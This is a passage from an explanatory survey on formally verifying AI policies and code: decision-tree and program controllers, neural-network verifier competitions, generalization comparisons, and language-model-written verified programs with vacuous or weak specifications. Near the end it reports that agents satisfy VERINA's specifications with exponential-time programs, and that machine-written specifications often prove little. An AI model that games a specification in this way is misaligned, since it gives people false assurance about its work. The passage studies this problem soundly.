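Bastani and colleagues used this method on a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall. The game has infinitely many possible states and can go on forever, so they proved only that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed time. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit up or down per step, so 40 steps are enough. Applying this result repeatedly shows that the tree never loses.

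The first attempt at the proof failed, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 trial games. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers found two repairs, and with either one the proof took less than five seconds. One added a node to the tree to handle these cases. The other changed the game instead of the program, by making the paddle one unit longer.

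| Task | Size of tree | Property proved | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes before the repair | The tree never loses | The ball's vertical speed must stay above a minimum |
| Moving a cart without dropping the pole on it | 3 nodes | The pole stays up | Ten steps, with linear physics |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes | Cart and pole settle at the target | Starts very close to the target, with approximate physics |
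| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to a state don't change the action | Five states |

The trees in the table matched their teachers' perfect scores. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4 percent less reward than its teacher network, and the paper reports no proof about that tree.

A perfect score also did not guarantee the stability the researchers wanted. The first tree for balancing the pole earned full reward, but neither it nor its teacher ever settled at the target, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. The researchers had to train another tree, using a teacher designed for stability.

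In Atari Pong, VIPER's tree works with positions and speeds that other software extracts from the screen, so the proof doesn't cover errors in that software. A proof about the rules of a hybrid system with a reasoning shortcut has the same gap, because it assumes that what the system labels "pedestrian" is a pedestrian. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's deeper trees are also too large for people to follow.

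### A short program that drives a car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) also start from a trained network, but they look for a short program that imitates it. A person first writes a sketch that fixes the program's general form. In their main test, on the car-racing simulator TORCS, the program had to switch between simple controllers that respond to how far a reading is from its target, how far off it has been recently and how fast it is changing.

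The search tries shorter programs first. If two programs have lap times within a second of each other, it keeps the one with fewer "if" statements. The program it found for acceleration reads only two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 on the sensor's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise.

This simplicity made the car slower. On the easier of two tracks, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap and the network took 54.3. On the harder track, Aalborg, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds, 45 percent longer than the network.

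Verma and colleagues proved a smoothness property: if the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the commands, such as that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They concede that these limits are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator already cuts off extreme commands. Neither kind of property implies that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the road, just as the simplified Pong had a model of its ball and paddle.

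### Proofs about the network itself

In 2018, decision trees were clearly easier to verify than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues needed less than three seconds to measure how robust their Atari Pong tree was in each of five states. For a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of the states and had not finished after an hour in the fifth. Verma and colleagues judged their network too large for any verifier available at the time.

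Modern verifiers start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron could produce. If every output in the final range satisfies the specification, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each, often thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

An annual competition tests these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 main sets, containing 3,373 problems, of which the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of these 24 sets.

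| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a simplified drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The drone problems are the closest to VIPER's. In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to prove a network controller stable was to check the possible states exhaustively, which was far too slow. The 2026 winner settled all 80 stability problems, with time limits that averaged less than half a minute. A small network trained to approximate the real equations stood in for the drone's physics, so these proofs have limits similar to VIPER's. Still, engineers can now get a proof for a small controller without replacing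 the network with a tree, so they can keep the network's better performance.

Difficulty depends on more than network size, since the vision transformers are far smaller than VGG-16. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the set's designers had removed almost all the problems with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a faulty proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The winner gave one wrong answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a wrong answer. Its makers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

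For images, the specifications mostly require robustness, meaning that the label must stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Nobody can write a formula for what makes an image show a pedestrian, so a network that mislabels a pedestrian can pass as long as it gives every slightly altered copy the same wrong label.

### Do programs cope better with new conditions?

Another argument for programs is that they keep working when conditions change. Verma and colleagues tested their programs and networks on four tracks that neither had seen in training. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on all of them.

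Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the networks had crashed because they drove too fast. The reward for driving was

β × (speed along the track) − (speed across it) − (speed × distance from the center line),

with β = 1. They trained new networks with β = 0.5, which made speed less valuable. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to finish it, and about seven in ten of those also finished each of two new tracks. Of 15 trained on Aalborg, only four learned to finish, but all four also finished both of the new tracks. They were faster than the program on Aalborg too, at 2 minutes 24 seconds per lap.

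These results show that networks can generalize in this game, but not that they do so as reliably as the programs. Most training runs failed outright, which is easy to notice. The three or four networks that finished the training track but crashed on a new one showed no sign of a problem beforehand.

In Karel, a world of robots on grids, programs had beaten neural networks because of a difference in their inputs. The programs received only the neighboring cells, while some of the networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input plus its last action, and trained it on small grids. On grids of 100 by 100 cells, it scored perfectly on four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs. Limiting a learner's input works somewhat like a simplicity prior, since it removes many of the unintended rules the learner could otherwise have learned.

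The third comparison, on getting a car out of a tight parking space, had no clear winner. Two of 30 programs handled all 100 test positions and none of the 15 networks did, but the average success rates were 16 percent for programs and 18 percent for networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the racing programs, including those from the follow-up *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), would also fail on new tracks if program search could optimize speed as well as network training does. They think programs have an advantage in tasks that need an organized memory. In a maze with few walls, a language model wrote a standard search algorithm that works on mazes of any size, while networks rarely solved even the small training mazes. This was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

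### Proofs are now cheap

Language models can write a program, its specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. Tools such as Dafny, Verus and Lean then check the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) tested each step of producing verified code separately on 1,006 programming competition problems. With one attempt per problem, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 98 percent, a correct specification for 57 percent and an acceptable proof for 14 percent. It got all three right for 7 percent.

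Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported that agents had proved every theorem in the benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports resolving all 189 tasks of another benchmark, VERINA, "by proof or refutation". A refutation shows that a program and its specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

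The VeriContest proofs used the benchmark's expert-reviewed specifications. When a machine also writes the specification, a proof can establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method for producing verified Python programs. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the results on one benchmark, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about its answers.

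Other specifications have a postcondition that is too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a model that had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. The model wrote only that the two numbers must not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

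Vempaty and colleagues also measured how often verified programs are wrong. Their system requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On one Rust benchmark, 11 percent of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests, and on another, 15 percent of 1,545 did. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust. The specifications failed more often than the programs. Of 1,316 programs on the second benchmark that were verified and also passed the tests, only 41 percent had specifications that passed a further check for correctness.

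A specification can also omit something that seemed too obvious to state. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy VERINA's specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially, because the specifications don't cover speed.

### Inferring the specification from examples

A spreadsheet user supplies examples but no specification. A system could try to infer a specification from the examples and then prove that its program meets it. The table lists five postconditions that fit both "Ada Lovelace" and "Alan Turing", and shows which of three programs meet each one for all names of two or more words.

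| Postcondition | "Second word" | "Last word" | "Everything after the first word" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output is fine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The output is one word of the name | Yes | Yes | No |
| The output is the second word | Yes | No | No |
| The output is the last word | No | Yes | No |
| The output is everything after the first word | No | No | Yes |

Every program in the table meets at least one of these postconditions and violates another, so the system has to choose among specifications just as it had to choose among programs. Preferring the shortest specification is worse than preferring the shortest program, because the shortest specification allows any program. A verifier will not reject such a specification, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that the Java verifier OpenJML accepts the empty specification "ensures true".

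The system could instead choose the specification with the same prior it used for programs. If that prior favors "second word", the system will infer that the output must be the second word, and then prove that its program returns the second word. Any consistent program can be proved correct in this way, against a specification that requires the output to equal whatever the program returns, so the proof adds no evidence about what the user wanted.

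Inferring a specification from existing code carries a similar risk. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives models a written requirement and a C program that may be wrong. If a model copies the program's mistake into the specification, the faulty program passes verification.

New information has to come from another source, such as a description in words. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions language models wrote from such descriptions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. Daikon, a tool that infers properties from observed program runs, missed some of these bugs. If the specification comes from a description and the program comes from examples, a failed proof shows that the two disagree. A successful proof is less reassuring if the same model wrote both, since both may contain the same misreading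 of the request.

Examples of wrong outputs also help rule out postconditions. Once the user says that "van" is wrong for "Vincent van Gogh", the first three postconditions in the table are ruled out because they all allow it.

### Checking a specification instead of the code

Somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right, but this can be much easier than checking the code. The specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list needs only two conditions: the result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger. For the list 5, 3, 7, these rule out returning 0. A reader can judge the conditions without following the algorithm or the proof, and they stay the same however long the program is and however it is rewritten.

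The saving is smaller for harder problems. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33, although the reader can also skip the proof, which has a median of 94 lines. Short specifications can also be misleading, as the low accuracy of Siu and colleagues' participants showed. Even the experts who reviewed VeriContest's specifications missed gaps. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The approved postcondition also allowed the answer −9 and −8.

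Xie and colleagues found this gap by turning postconditions into programs that accept or reject an output, and running them on thousands of deliberately wrong answers. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about one for every 17 problems. The method can also produce examples of what a specification allows, which Siu and colleagues advise showing to people. Most people would find it easier to see that −9 is not a position in a list than to see what is missing from 26 lines of logic.

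This method can't reveal every omission. Xie and colleagues could convert only 85 percent of the postconditions automatically, and the method misses any omission that doesn't cause a postcondition to accept one of the wrong answers. It also can't detect a missing limit on running time, because a program that takes exponentially long still eventually gives the right output.
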